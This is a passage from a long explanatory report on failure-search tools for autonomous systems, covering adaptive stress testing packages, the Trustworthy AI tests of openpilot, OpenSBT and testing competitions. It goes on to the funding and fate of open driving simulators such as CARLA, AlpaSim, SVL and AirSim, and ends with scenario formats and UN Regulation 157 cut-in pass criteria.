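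The zero for the navigation database could mean that GE's existing development tests, which use combinations of waypoints from that database, miss real faults. It could also mean that the faults occur only on routes that no published procedure uses. An expert chose the average spacing and direction of the simulated waypoints, so the study can't show how often an airline would enter such a flight plan. Moss and colleagues add that someone would have to run each failure through the full flight management system to learn whether it mattered. They passed the failures to the system's engineers.

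The reward function also needed changing, and another developer should be careful about copying the new version. Moss and colleagues wanted severe failures as well as likely ones, so they defined a miss distance

d = 100 × log(10 / largest discrepancy in feet)

which is negative when a failure occurs. The reward at the end of a run is log p − d, and they multiply it by 100 if the run ended in failure. Suppose a flight plan has a log-probability of −200. A discrepancy of 9 feet, which is not a failure, scores about −211. A discrepancy of three nautical miles scores about +55,000, as intended. But a discrepancy of 20 feet, which is a failure, scores about −13,000, because the multiplication makes a negative number worse. As printed, the formula would steer the search away from small failures. That did little harm at GE, where the discrepancies were huge, and Moss and colleagues themselves warn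 that the formula may not suit other problems.

### What happened to the code

The GE study produced POMDPStressTesting.jl, a package inspired by the earlier AdaptiveStressTesting.jl. It differs mainly in following the conventions of POMDPs.jl, an existing family of Julia software for decision problems, so it can reuse that family's tree search. Moss and colleagues had modified the tree search for GE's predictor, part of a flight management system, and they merged their changes into the shared package, MCTS.jl. People who use MCTS.jl for work unrelated to safety now have those changes too.

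GE did not have to publish its predictor for any of this. As with the AST Toolbox, the user connects a private system through a few functions, which can call a C++, Python or MATLAB program or run an executable file.

Robert Moss also submitted the package to the Journal of Open Source Software, where two reviewers examined it. The journal published the resulting paper, *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021), seven months after submission. According to the project's page, SISL's *POMDPStressTesting*, the package is intended to help developers test systems before deployment. The page lists two existing uses, aircraft collision avoidance and GE's trajectory predictor. Lee and Kochenderfer worked on both.

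NASA has its own implementation, Lipkis and Agogino's *AdaStress*, which supports both of the earlier studies' ways of controlling a simulator. In black-box mode, the search sets the random seed, as in the ACAS X study. In gray-box mode, it chooses the disturbances directly, as in the crosswalk study. The package includes a worked collision avoidance example and tools for plotting results.

Again, the people overlap. Adrian Agogino had already worked with Lee and Kochenderfer on a 2019 study that applied the method to trajectory planning, using sensor noise as the disturbance. Lee's doctoral thesis from the same year has AdaStress in its title. NASA's catalogue entry for the tool lists Ames as its owner and only user, but the entry is in a handbook for NASA's own software engineers, so it may not record users elsewhere.

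A textbook has a better chance of reaching people who have never met the inventors. Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the ACAS X, crosswalk and GE papers, also co-wrote *Algorithms for Validation*, the free textbook mentioned earlier, which MIT Press is due to publish in print in November 2026. A reader can learn from a book why a search needs a probability model, which is hard to work out from source code.

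### A method that stayed with its owner

Trustworthy AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, made TrustworthySearch, the only commercial product in the 2020 survey to estimate failure probabilities. The company published its approach but kept the product proprietary. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) demonstrated the approach on openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. The three had no affiliation with Comma AI, but they could test openpilot because Comma AI had released its source code. They ran the tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

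The researchers had openpilot's source code, but they had to adapt it before they could run it in a simulator. Comma AI had designed openpilot for its own camera hardware and distributed the neural networks as files compiled for a phone chip. The researchers made a modified copy, TestPilot, that runs on ordinary computers. They wrote a fake camera that feeds simulated images to the software, and they replaced the real clock with the simulator's. They also made the control components run in a fixed order, so that the researchers could repeat an experiment exactly. Finally, they replaced the lowest layer of control, which adjusts steering and throttle 100 times a second, with a simpler version inside the simulator. A developer who sees "works on any black box" on a tool's page should expect to do similar work.

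Norden and colleagues tested openpilot in simulated runs of up to ten seconds on about a kilometre of highway, with five other vehicles and varying weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included some extremely near misses. Roughly 1 in 10,000 runs failed. At about 20 metres per second, 10,000 ten-second runs cover about 1,250 miles, so they reported one failure per 1,250 miles.

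This number shouldn't be read as openpilot's crash rate. The simulation had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used to help detect vehicles, because CARLA had no radar model at the time. It also left out the system that disengages openpilot when the driver looks away. Converting simulations to miles assumes that every stretch of highway is like the one in the test, including the traffic around the car. The reference value itself has a relative error of around 25%, because it came from about 160,000 random simulations, which at this rate would contain only about 16 failures.

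The evidence for the method's efficiency is better. The method combines multilevel splitting with importance sampling, using a neural network that learns what the failures look like and generates more of them. For rare events, random simulation needed about 100 times as many runs to reach the same precision. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of ten at most, and for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, random simulation was more efficient.

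The most useful finding for Comma AI was probably a crash in direct sunlight. The vision software lost sight of the car ahead and correctly reported high uncertainty about that car's position. The planning software gave this uncertainty too little weight, acted on a position estimate that had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this. The search could find the crash without access to openpilot's internals, but the researchers needed openpilot's debugging output to explain it.

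Waymo later bought Trustworthy AI, according to Qualified Health's *about us* page. The Org's *Aman Sinha*, a profile of a Trustworthy AI co-founder, dates the purchase to 2021 and lists Sinha as working at Waymo from July of that year. Neither page comes from Waymo, but Qualified Health's chief executive, Justin Norden, also co-founded Trustworthy AI.

Outsiders still had access to the paper, which includes pseudocode for the basic splitting algorithm, which was never secret, and enough detail about the openpilot failures for Comma AI to act on them. CARLA and openpilot also remained open. Outsiders stood to lose the finished product, with its engineering and support. It is unclear whether Waymo continued to offer the product to anyone else.

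They also lost an independent tester. Trustworthy AI had designed its tool so that a customer needed to reveal only one number per simulation, a measure of how dangerous the run was. That arrangement is sensible with a neutral supplier, but a self-driving company might hesitate to send those numbers to Waymo. Stanford's researchers could also join a car company, but the copies of their toolbox that people had already downloaded would keep working, and the licence would let others maintain them.

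### An open framework at a car supplier

Engineers at DENSO, a large supplier of car parts, have used OpenSBT, an open framework that searches for failures by connecting search algorithms to driving simulators (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023). Sorokin, Munaro and Safin work at fortiss, a research institute owned by the state of Bavaria, and wrote the paper with two DENSO engineers. The framework is available for commercial and academic use.

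OpenSBT addresses the problem that Trustworthy AI had solved by hand for a single system. Connecting a search algorithm to a simulator takes a lot of engineering, and Sorokin and colleagues say the resulting code is often inaccessible because of intellectual property concerns, or hard to adapt to another simulator. OpenSBT separates the search algorithm from the simulator, so a user can replace the simulator without rewriting the search.

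The example is automatic emergency braking. A car drives along a straight road, and a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The search varies the speed of the car (1 to 22 metres per second), the speed of the pedestrian (0.5 to 3 metres per second) and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (up to 60 metres). It tries to minimise the smallest distance between them and maximise the car's speed at that moment. An evolutionary algorithm runs a group of test cases, keeps the best ones, and combines and alters them to make the next group. Unlike adaptive stress testing, the search does not factor in how probable each case is.

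The fortiss researchers tested their own braking system in CARLA. DENSO's system was a Simulink model and ran in Prescan, a commercial simulator, so DENSO still had to pay for other software even though the framework was free. The library that OpenSBT uses did not include the search algorithm for the second test, so the researchers added it themselves.

After a search, OpenSBT uses a decision tree to describe where the failures are. In the CARLA example, one description was a car speed below 8.33 metres per second, or 30 km/h. Most people would expect a braking system to have more trouble at high speed, so an engineer who saw this result would go back and check the braking software, the simulator and the search settings.

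DENSO's engineers then used the framework to compare several evolutionary algorithms on an emergency braking system. They said OpenSBT made it easier to test with different algorithms and compare the results. Sorokin and colleagues give no figures for hours saved or faults found. They planned a better evaluation, in which groups of master's students would do the same testing tasks, some with OpenSBT and some building everything from scratch, and the researchers would time each task.

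*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) also reports using OpenSBT, in tests of an automated valet parking system in FOCETA, a European research project. The project used OpenSBT to find critical scenarios, which then became the final tests for the parking system. fortiss was a partner in FOCETA, and DENSO led its valet parking work, so this second report comes from the same collaborators as the first. The DENSO case shows that an industrial team could use an open framework when it had ready access to the developers, but not that a small company could do the same with only the download and the tutorial.

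### Competitions between tools

Competitions can spread methods between groups that don't work together. The organisers publish a set of problems, each with a system to test and a requirement to break, and entrants run their tools on them. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for tools that analyse cyber-physical systems, has a category for falsification. Because everyone works on the same problems, researchers can see when a rival's algorithm needs far fewer simulations, which gives them a reason to adopt it.

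Developers also adopt each other's benchmark problems. Moss and colleagues planned to add falsification benchmarks from the literature to POMDPStressTesting.jl, which would let users compare the package with tools from a different research tradition. Such comparisons need care, because a benchmark that rewards finding any failure quickly is a poor measure of a tool designed to find the most likely failure.

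Competitions also affect what people build. The search-based software testing competitions of 2021 and 2022 called for tools that generate roads on which a lane-keeping system would fail. Several groups built such tools, but Sorokin and colleagues point out that each works with one simulator and one type of driving system. That is reasonable for a competition entry, but a company with a different simulator would have to rebuild the tool's connections before using the winning idea.

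A tool can do well in a competition without its code being available, as was the case with falsify, the most successful tool in the 2019 contest. Organisers who want to spread usable tools as well as ideas could require entrants to release software that others can run.

### What stars, downloads and citations measure

GitHub, which hosts most of this software, lets users star a project. In counts taken on different dates, the AST Toolbox had 35 stars, POMDPStressTesting.jl had 16 and AdaStress had 3. AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars that Microsoft has since stopped developing, had about 17,500.

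AirSim's lead in stars does not show that it has done hundreds of times as much for safety, because a star is closer to a bookmark than to a record of use. A simulator with attractive graphics appeals to students, hobbyists and researchers in many fields, while a tool for finding probable failures interests a small group of specialists. People rarely remove their stars, so the total is weak evidence of whether anyone still uses a project. The stars for adaptive stress testing are also divided among several packages, and star counts do not measure the changes that the GE study contributed to MCTS.jl.

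Still, the low numbers are some evidence against wide adoption by small companies. If hundreds of them had adopted these packages, a few more of their engineers would probably have clicked the button. The numbers also fit the rest of the history, in which most of the documented users knew the developers.

Download counts come closer to measuring use, but they can overstate or understate it. Automated systems may download a package again each time they test a change to some other program, so one team can generate thousands of downloads. A large company may download a package once, store it on an internal server and use it in every department. A download also doesn't show whether anyone got the tool to work with their own simulator, which took considerable effort at both GE and Trustworthy AI.

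Citations show that researchers know about a method, but they may cite it to reject it. Norden and colleagues cite both the ACAS X and the crosswalk papers as examples of an approach that needs a "white-box" model of the system, and they present their own method as the alternative. This citation still counts towards the influence of adaptive stress testing. Their criticism is doubtful, because Lee and colleagues had tested ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Moss and colleagues explain more accurately that the search may need access to probabilities in the simulated environment but treats the system under test as a black box. Trustworthy AI's method also needs a probability model of the environment.

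Most industrial use does not appear in citations. An engineer who finds a fault with a free tool and fixes it before launch has no reason to write a paper, and the employer may have good reasons to forbid one. GE's use is publicly known because Stanford and NASA researchers wrote about it.

A named user who did not help develop the tool is better evidence than any of these counts, especially if the user reports what the tool found and what changed as a result. By that standard, CARLA and openpilot are the clearest success for open release in this history. A company that kept its own product closed and had no affiliation with Comma AI used both and found a dangerous fault in how openpilot handled sunlight.

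## Open simulators, who pays for them, and what happens when support ends

Trustworthy AI could test openpilot without first building a simulator because CARLA already existed. Most of the methods described so far also need a simulator. A search algorithm is a fairly small program, but a simulator needs streets, vehicles, weather, sensors and traffic, and someone has to keep it working as graphics cards and operating systems change. Several organisations have paid for this work and given away the result, though two of them, LG and Microsoft, have stopped.

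### One cycle of the loop

A closed-loop simulator repeats a short cycle, often ten times per simulated second. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* gives the order of events in AlpaSim, an open simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA:

1. The simulator keeps track of the scene, including where every vehicle and pedestrian is.
2. A renderer computes what the tested vehicle's sensors would pick up.
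3. The system under test receives this sensor data and plans a path.
4. A controller and a simple vehicle model work out how the vehicle would follow that path. A physics module keeps it on the ground.
5. A traffic simulator moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians.
6. The new positions become the starting point for the next cycle.

In CARLA, driving software can send commands directly. As Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) explain in *PCLA*, a paper on testing driving software in CARLA, each command sets the throttle, steering, brakes and gears for a single frame.

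Suppose the hospital shuttle is travelling at 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) when a visitor steps out 9 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 metres, so a shuttle that brakes at once stops 3 metres short of her. But the shuttle covers 0.6 metres per cycle, so if its software needs five cycles to recognise the visitor, it travels 3 metres before braking and stops just as it reaches her. An open-loop test would show only that the brake command came half a second late.

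The vehicle model can change the outcome as much as the software. If the brakes slow the vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second on wet tarmac, stopping takes 9 metres, and there is no margin even with an instant reaction.

Testers also have to decide whether the simulated clock keeps running while the software computes. If the simulator pauses until the software answers, slow software appears to react instantly. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, AlpaSim lets users add artificial delays, which can make the timing more realistic.

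### Drawn streets and reconstructed ones

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine made by Epic Games. Its streets, buildings and vehicles are digital models made for it. A server program runs the simulated world, and client programs connect to it to add pedestrians, change the weather or drive a vehicle. Several clients can connect at once, so a search algorithm could control a pedestrian while the shuttle's software drives.

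The current release, CARLA 1.0, has 15 maps, 26 vehicles and 37 pedestrians, according to CARLA's website. The simulator can also report what every part of each camera image actually shows, so a tester can tell whether the driving software missed a pedestrian or detected her and failed to brake. Users who only want to test planning can turn off the graphics to save time, but this leaves the camera software untested.

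AlpaSim starts from recordings of real drives. Its default renderer, NuRec, uses data from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to build a three-dimensional scene out of a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs. NuRec can then compute the view from positions the recording car never occupied, so the car being tested can steer its own course. AlpaSim launched in January 2026 with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours in total.

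NVIDIA split AlpaSim into separate programs for the driving software, renderer, traffic, controller and physics, with another program to coordinate them. They can run on different graphics cards. If rendering a frame and running the driving software each take 50 milliseconds, each program spends half its time waiting for the other when there is only one scene. Adding a second scene lets the renderer work on one while the driving software works on the other, so the same hardware can complete twice as many runs in the same time.

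Users can also replace one program and keep the rest. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) kept the traffic, physics and starting positions the same and replaced only the renderer, NuRec, with a generative model that creates the camera images during the drive. Any consistent change in the driving must come from the images. A small developer could use the same method to check whether a crash depends on the renderer.

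AlpaSim's main weakness is how it simulates other road users. In the AlpaSim challenge, a public contest for driving models, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting openpilot for the contest. If the tested car brakes where the car that made the recording kept going, the vehicle behind may hit it. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), which tests a driving model in AlpaSim, counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. That makes the score fairer but doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted. NVIDIA has said it will add more traffic models.

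*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar view of the two approaches. It considers Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA tests with reactive traffic, well suited to studying interaction and errors that build up over a long drive, and it credits AlpaSim with realistic sensor data. For the shuttle company, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | CARLA | AlpaSim with replayed traffic |
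|---|---|---|
| Does the camera software recognise people on real streets? | Weak evidence, because the people are digital models | Better evidence, for streets like the recorded ones |
| Does the shuttle cope with a reversing ambulance? | Yes, it can test this once someone builds the scene | Only if a recording contains one |
| Do other drivers make room when the shuttle pulls out? | Yes, as far as the traffic model is realistic | No |
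| Can the shuttle complete a ten-minute route? | Yes | No, because the scenes last 20 seconds |

The second row became less of a problem for AlpaSim in March 2026, when NVIDIA made NuRec generally available. The shuttle company can now record its own campus and test on the result, if its recording vehicle has suitable cameras and a spinning lidar.

The two simulators are also becoming more alike. CARLA (2025) announced support for NuRec in its release notes for version 0.9.16. According to CARLA's guide to the feature, CARLA supplies the map and the actors, and NuRec returns the images. A company that chooses one simulator today can therefore still use some of what the other offers.

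### Why organisations give simulators away

NVIDIA's stated goal is to give researchers and developers a flexible, fast and scalable platform for evaluating driving models and eventually training them. NVIDIA adds in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) that it hopes to speed up the whole industry. It doesn't mention selling chips as a reason. But the NuRec renderer needs an NVIDIA graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, according to its download page, *Neural Reconstruction Container*, so a popular AlpaSim presumably helps NVIDIA sell hardware.

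*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* trained its driving model on Huawei chips and ran it on them during the tests, but ran AlpaSim on four NVIDIA cards. Because the model and the simulator run as separate programs, the model could be tested on hardware from an NVIDIA competitor, but the simulation still required NVIDIA's hardware.

Hardware sales are probably only part of the explanation. NVIDIA uses AlpaSim to evaluate and train its own driving models, so it would have had to pay for much of the work anyway. It also released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenDriveLab's copy of the project page, *AlpaSim*. A competitor could legally write a renderer for other chips and plug it in, but would have to start from scratch because NuRec is under NVIDIA's own software licence.

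CARLA's introduction for new users lists helping to democratise research on automated driving as one of the project's main goals. The non-profit Embodied AI Foundation and the Computer Vision Center, a research institute, maintain the simulator. CARLA's documentation also names NVIDIA as a sponsor and technology contributor. Users pay very little directly. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *carla-simulator*, a page that tracks GitHub donations, listed one current sponsor and eight past ones, while more than 12,000 people had starred the project. The minimum donation was two dollars.

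Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, is paying for the open release of an AI driving system, rather than a simulator for testing one. On 13 October 2026, it agreed with KE:SAI, a non-profit research lab in Tübingen and Paris, to develop the system and publish the code, trained models and datasets. The partners want other developers to use it as a common reference when they benchmark their own systems. According to KE:SAI (2026), carmakers and suppliers currently depend on technology that they cannot inspect, adapt or reproduce. Valeo's stated aim is a shared foundation for the European car industry.

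Valeo, which had sales of €20.9 billion in 2025, may also have a commercial motive, although the announcement doesn't give one. If carmakers can build on a free driving model, they would have less reason to buy a complete closed system from one of Valeo's rivals, but they would still need parts. The partners have not announced a budget or a release date. Money also came from kyutai, another open-science lab, whose donation launched KE:SAI in May 2026.

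Free releases can make each other more useful. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, supports VaVAM, a driving model from Valeo's research lab, and a version of TransFuser, a model from KE:SAI's founders. This gives NVIDIA more models for its simulator and lets the model developers test for free.

Public money often pays for the software that connects open simulators to the driving software tested in them. The European Union, for example, funded PCLA, which Tehrani and colleagues released. People who develop test methods need driving software to test, and they rarely want to train their own. One source is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest for driving software, but the contest's code relied on CARLA 0.9.10 when the latest version was 0.9.15. Anyone who wanted to test the entries on a current version first had to understand and rewrite that code. PCLA does this work for nine of the entries.

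Public programmes can also influence what a project develops. According to *CARLA teams up with Neya Systems to upgrade to Unreal Engine 5* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), CARLA's move to a new game engine grew out of the needs of Applied Research Associates, which was developing a virtual testbed for a medical triage competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The move also gave self-driving researchers better graphics. It is less clear who would fund routine repairs, since a grant or contract usually has to produce something new.

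A foundation can spread the cost among its members. Minutes published by the Autoware Foundation (2022) show that its member companies send engineers to working groups on simulation, hardware and other shared problems. In January 2022, the members were merging software from one member, the Japanese company TIER IV, into a common version of Autoware. They were also moving over useful parts of an older version before ending its development. Members presumably join to share costs and influence the result. But a foundation can maintain only what its members hand over, as Autoware's users learned at the same meeting.

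### LG's simulator and its missing server

LG's research lab in America developed SVL Simulator for cars and robots. It connected with little extra work to Autoware and to Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. LG suspended development of the simulator on 1 January 2022 and told the Autoware Foundation on 19 January. Management had directed the engineers to areas "more strategically important to LG's business", and LG would also leave the foundation.

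LG told users it would release no new versions or bug fixes in 2022. It promised to make a reasonable effort to keep its websites running until at least 30 June. It left the source code on GitHub, where anyone could copy and change it and more than 500 copies already existed.

However, the latest version, 2021.3, needed LG's cloud service, WISE, to download maps and vehicles and to create and launch simulations. LG had no plans to release WISE's source code or to transfer the service or the simulator to anyone else. When a participant in the Autoware meeting asked about running everything locally, LG answered that users might be able to load local files from the command line, but that it didn't have the resources to make every asset and the user interface open source.

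The licence was another obstacle, because it allowed people to modify the simulator and share their versions but not to sell them or use them commercially. In the terms used earlier, SVL was therefore source available rather than open source. A company that wanted to maintain it as a paid service would have needed LG's permission.

Volunteers wrote a replacement for WISE that runs on the user's computer. The user installs it, downloads the maps and vehicles from a shared Google Drive folder, and changes a settings file so the simulator connects to the local server instead of LG's. On 30 June 2022, the last day LG had promised to keep its service running, the volunteers added instructions for installing map data they had saved from WISE.

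The replacement restored basic functions, letting users view maps and vehicles, connect the simulator and start simulations controlled by their own programs. Its developers still listed several missing functions, including new sensor set-ups for vehicles, new simulation templates and the ability to spread work over several machines. That might have been enough for someone who only needed to repeat an old test, but not for the shuttle company, which would want to change the sensors on its virtual vehicle.

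Several of the Autoware members' projects depended on SVL. One group was adding a model of an airport vehicle. LG's engineers had just connected the simulator to the foundation's scenario software, but participants were still discussing whether they could publish the code, and one suggested sharing it as a zip file. Another group was preparing a hackathon and a cloud-based teaching kit. The hackathon could go ahead in February, but nobody yet knew how to offer the kit after June.

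Participants asked about a replacement with active support and were told that TIER IV was developing its own simulator. CARLA is now another option because Autoware runs in it without extra connecting software. Neither fact shows how many SVL users switched or how much work it took them.

### AirSim and its successor

Microsoft Research created AirSim in 2017 as an add-on for Unreal Engine 4. It first supported drones, and later cars and other robots. DroneDJ (2022) reported on 18 July that Microsoft was launching Project AirSim, a new platform for companies building autonomous aircraft, and retiring the open-source original. According to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*, the old code stayed available but would receive no further updates.

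AirSim's users were better off than SVL's because the simulator had a permissive MIT licence and they could keep running it without a Microsoft server. However, AirSim was built on a game engine that the engine's developer was replacing. Other developers moved it to Unreal Engine 5 under the name Colosseum. At least one copy of Colosseum is now archived too, with a note directing users to Project AirSim.

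That recommendation makes sense because Project AirSim has become open source. IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim* explains that the current developers are former Microsoft engineers who decided to continue the project after Microsoft discontinued it. The code is under the MIT licence and carries copyright notices from both Microsoft and IAMAI. Microsoft launched the platform for industry customers, but it is now free to everyone, including the researchers who lost support for the original AirSim.

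The first packaged version of Project AirSim, AirSim's successor, came out on 30 July 2025, three years after Microsoft announced the end of AirSim. About ten months later it was still the only packaged version, according to Gitpedia's *iamaisim/ProjectAirSim*. Developers can build the program from source, so the lack of newer packages doesn't prove that work has stopped. IAMAI sells support to businesses, which gives it an income that Microsoft's research project never had.

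Existing AirSim users can't install Project AirSim over the old version, but IAMAI provides a guide to converting AirSim environments and the programs that control them. Project AirSim's build instructions specify Unreal Engine 5.2, while CARLA has reached 5.8, so Project AirSim may soon face another engine upgrade. For now, the project depends heavily on IAMAI, a small company, which argues that the project can thrive only if it is built by many people together, "not by a single corporation".

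### What made a simulator survivable

The four simulators differ in ways that help explain what happened to their users.

| | SVL Simulator | AirSim | CARLA | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or current owner | LG | Microsoft | Non-profit foundation and research institute | NVIDIA |
| Code licence | LG's own, no commercial use | MIT | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Needs the owner's server to run | Yes, in the last version | No | No | No |
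| Important outside dependency | LG's cloud service | Unreal Engine 4 | Unreal Engine 5 | NuRec and NVIDIA graphics cards |
| Support | Ended January 2022 | Ended July 2022, successor available | Active | Active |

Reliance on the hosted service did the most damage. Once LG switched off WISE, even users who wanted no improvements would be unable to run the simulator normally. This is particularly serious for safety evidence. If the shuttle company's safety case relies on a thousand simulated crossings, an assessor may ask the company to rerun them two years later, perhaps with a corrected brake model.

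Open assets matter for the same reason, since a simulator is of little use without maps and vehicles. SVL's volunteers spent much of their effort saving files that LG had hosted. CARLA's developers license their own assets under CC-BY, according to CARLA's project page, so anyone may copy and adapt them if they credit the source. AlpaSim's users can download and store the reconstructed scenes, but they would still need NuRec to display them, and they can't repair NuRec themselves if it stops working with a future graphics card. AlpaSim lets users replace NuRec with another renderer, but somebody would have to write it.

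Finding a second maintainer is harder than choosing a licence. SVL was copied 500 times on GitHub, but anyone can make a copy by clicking a button, and doing so doesn't commit them to fixing the software. AirSim survived because people who already understood the code chose to keep working on it, and the licence let them build a business on it. SVL's licence would have prevented its former engineers from doing the same. AlpaSim has many named contributors, but NVIDIA leads the project, so a change in the company's strategy could affect most of them at once.

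Neutral ownership seems to have helped CARLA, although one long-lived project is weak evidence. No single company can shut it down when that company's product plans change. CARLA still relies on sponsors, and NVIDIA's technologies now feature prominently in its releases. If NVIDIA withdrew, users would keep the simulator, but development would probably slow. The Autoware Foundation's neutrality did not protect SVL, because LG had never transferred the simulator to the foundation.

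Even an actively maintained project can release a version that some of its users can't adopt. When CARLA (2024) released version 0.10.0, the first on Unreal Engine 5, some functions and content from the previous version were missing, and peak speed in internal tests was only about 24 or 25 frames per second. The missing maps are back in version 1.0. Until then, a company that depended on one of them had to stay on the old version, which it could do because the old version ran on its own computers.

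Before adopting any simulator, a developer can test it for SVL's weakness. The developer can install the simulator on a spare computer from saved files, disconnect the computer from the internet, and try to repeat a test from the previous month.

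## Sharing scenarios, test procedures and pass criteria

A company that loses its simulator, as LG's users nearly did, can keep using its tests only if another simulator can run them. Common scenario formats make this possible and let developers with different simulators exchange tests. But two developers can run the same scenario and still disagree about whether the car passed, because the description left out details or because they applied different pass criteria.

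### What a scenario file contains

ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, publishes two formats that developers use together. OpenDRIVE describes the road, including the position and width of every lane. OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on it. In the 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO, a scenario is a text file with five main parts:

- the name of the road file
- a list of the vehicles and pedestrians, with their sizes and limits such as maximum braking
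- the starting situation (positions, speeds, weather and time of day)
- a series of events, each with a trigger and an action, such as "when the gap falls below 20 metres, move one lane to the left"
- a condition that ends the run.

A simulator needs an interpreter to run the file. This program translates the file into the simulator's own commands. At each time step, the interpreter checks which triggers have fired and starts the matching actions. It moves the scripted vehicles, while the system under test controls the tested car. CARLA has an interpreter, as does esmini, a small open-source simulator built to play these files. Each supports only part of the standard, so a file that runs in one may need changes before it runs in the other.

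The file contains no driving software and no model of the tested car's sensors. It also has no standard way to record a verdict, so the pass criterion must be defined elsewhere.

### A cut-in and its pass criterion

In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the tested car's lane just ahead of it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h without driver input. It describes a cut-in with five main parameters. The parameter values in this example are made up.

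| Parameter | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | Ve0 | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | Vo0 | 40 km/h |
| Gap between the tested car's front and the other car's rear | dx0 | 11.5 m |
| Sideways gap between the two cars | dy0 | 1.7 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | Vy | 1 m/s |

Both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and they start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide. The road is straight and dry.

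The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the other car keeps to its lower speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time to collision at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and v is the difference between the two speeds. The formula is easier to understand as a distance. Multiplying both sides by v gives

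gap > v² / 12 + 0.35v

The first term is the distance the tested car gains on the other car while braking at 6 m/s² until their speeds match. The second is the distance it gains during a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the gap is larger than the sum, a car that brakes with this delay and deceleration won't hit the other one.

In the example, v is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The other car has to move 1.15 metres sideways before its tyre reaches the line, which takes 1.15 seconds. By then, the gap has shrunk from 11.5 to 5.1 metres, and the time to collision is 0.92 seconds. This is above the threshold of 0.81 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision.

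With a starting gap of 10.5 metres, the time to collision would be 0.74 seconds and this requirement would no longer apply. The manufacturer would still have a general duty, because the regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

### What the description leaves open

Suppose a developer receives the scenario as a sentence: "At a distance of 11.5 metres, the other car changes lanes in 3.5 seconds." The car moves 3.5 metres sideways to change lanes, so its average sideways speed is still 1 metre per second, but the developer could turn the sentence into several different tests.

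OpenSCENARIO allows a lane change with either a steady sideways movement or a smooth one that starts and ends gently. With the smooth one, the tyre reaches the line after 1.36 seconds, when the gap is only 3.9 metres and the time to collision is 0.71 seconds, which is below the threshold. A crash would therefore break the specific cut-in requirement with the steady lane change but not with the smooth one.

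"Distance" is also ambiguous. OpenSCENARIO can measure the free space between two cars or the distance between their reference points, which are at their rear axles. If the 11.5 metres is measured between reference points, the free space is only 7 metres, and the gap is about 0.6 metres when the tyre reaches the line.

The trigger for the other car's movement can affect how much a system benefits from caution. If the other car starts moving at a fixed time, a system that has already slowed down because of slower traffic in the next lane has a larger gap and an easier test. If the other car starts moving only when the gap is 11.5 metres, slowing down early helps the system less.

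An OpenSCENARIO file can answer all three questions, which is a good reason to share files rather than descriptions. Simulators may still run the same file differently. One may move the other car exactly along its path, while another calculates the car's tyre forces and lets it lag behind. Rain may make the road slippery in one simulator and only change the picture in another. Developers who share scenarios therefore also need to share expected results, such as the gap when the tyre reaches the line, and say how far a correct run may differ from them.

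### Model drivers and the code for them

The regulation also has an annex with a different kind of pass criterion, based on two computer models of a competent and careful human driver. If the model driver would avoid a crash in a scenario, the crash counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too. The United Nations text offers the models as guidance.

In the first model, the simulated driver starts to notice a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The deceleration then increases over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

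The second model, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. It first checks whether the other car's sideways movement could lead to a collision. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. PFS measures how far the gap falls short of a comfortable safety distance, and CFS measures how close the cars are to an unavoidable crash. The braking, in metres per second every second, is

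- 4 × PFS, if CFS is 0
- 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS is above 0.

It starts after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. Applying the formula and both models to the example gives three different results:

| Criterion | Braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the main text | 1.50 s after the lane change begins | No collision, 0.6 m to spare |
| First model driver | 1.53 s | Collision at about 10 km/h |
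| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | No collision, at least 2.6 m to spare |

Braking starts at almost the same time in the formula and the first model, but the formula assumes it reaches full force immediately. A developer who relied on the first model would classify this crash as unpreventable, even though the main text of the regulation requires the system to avoid it.

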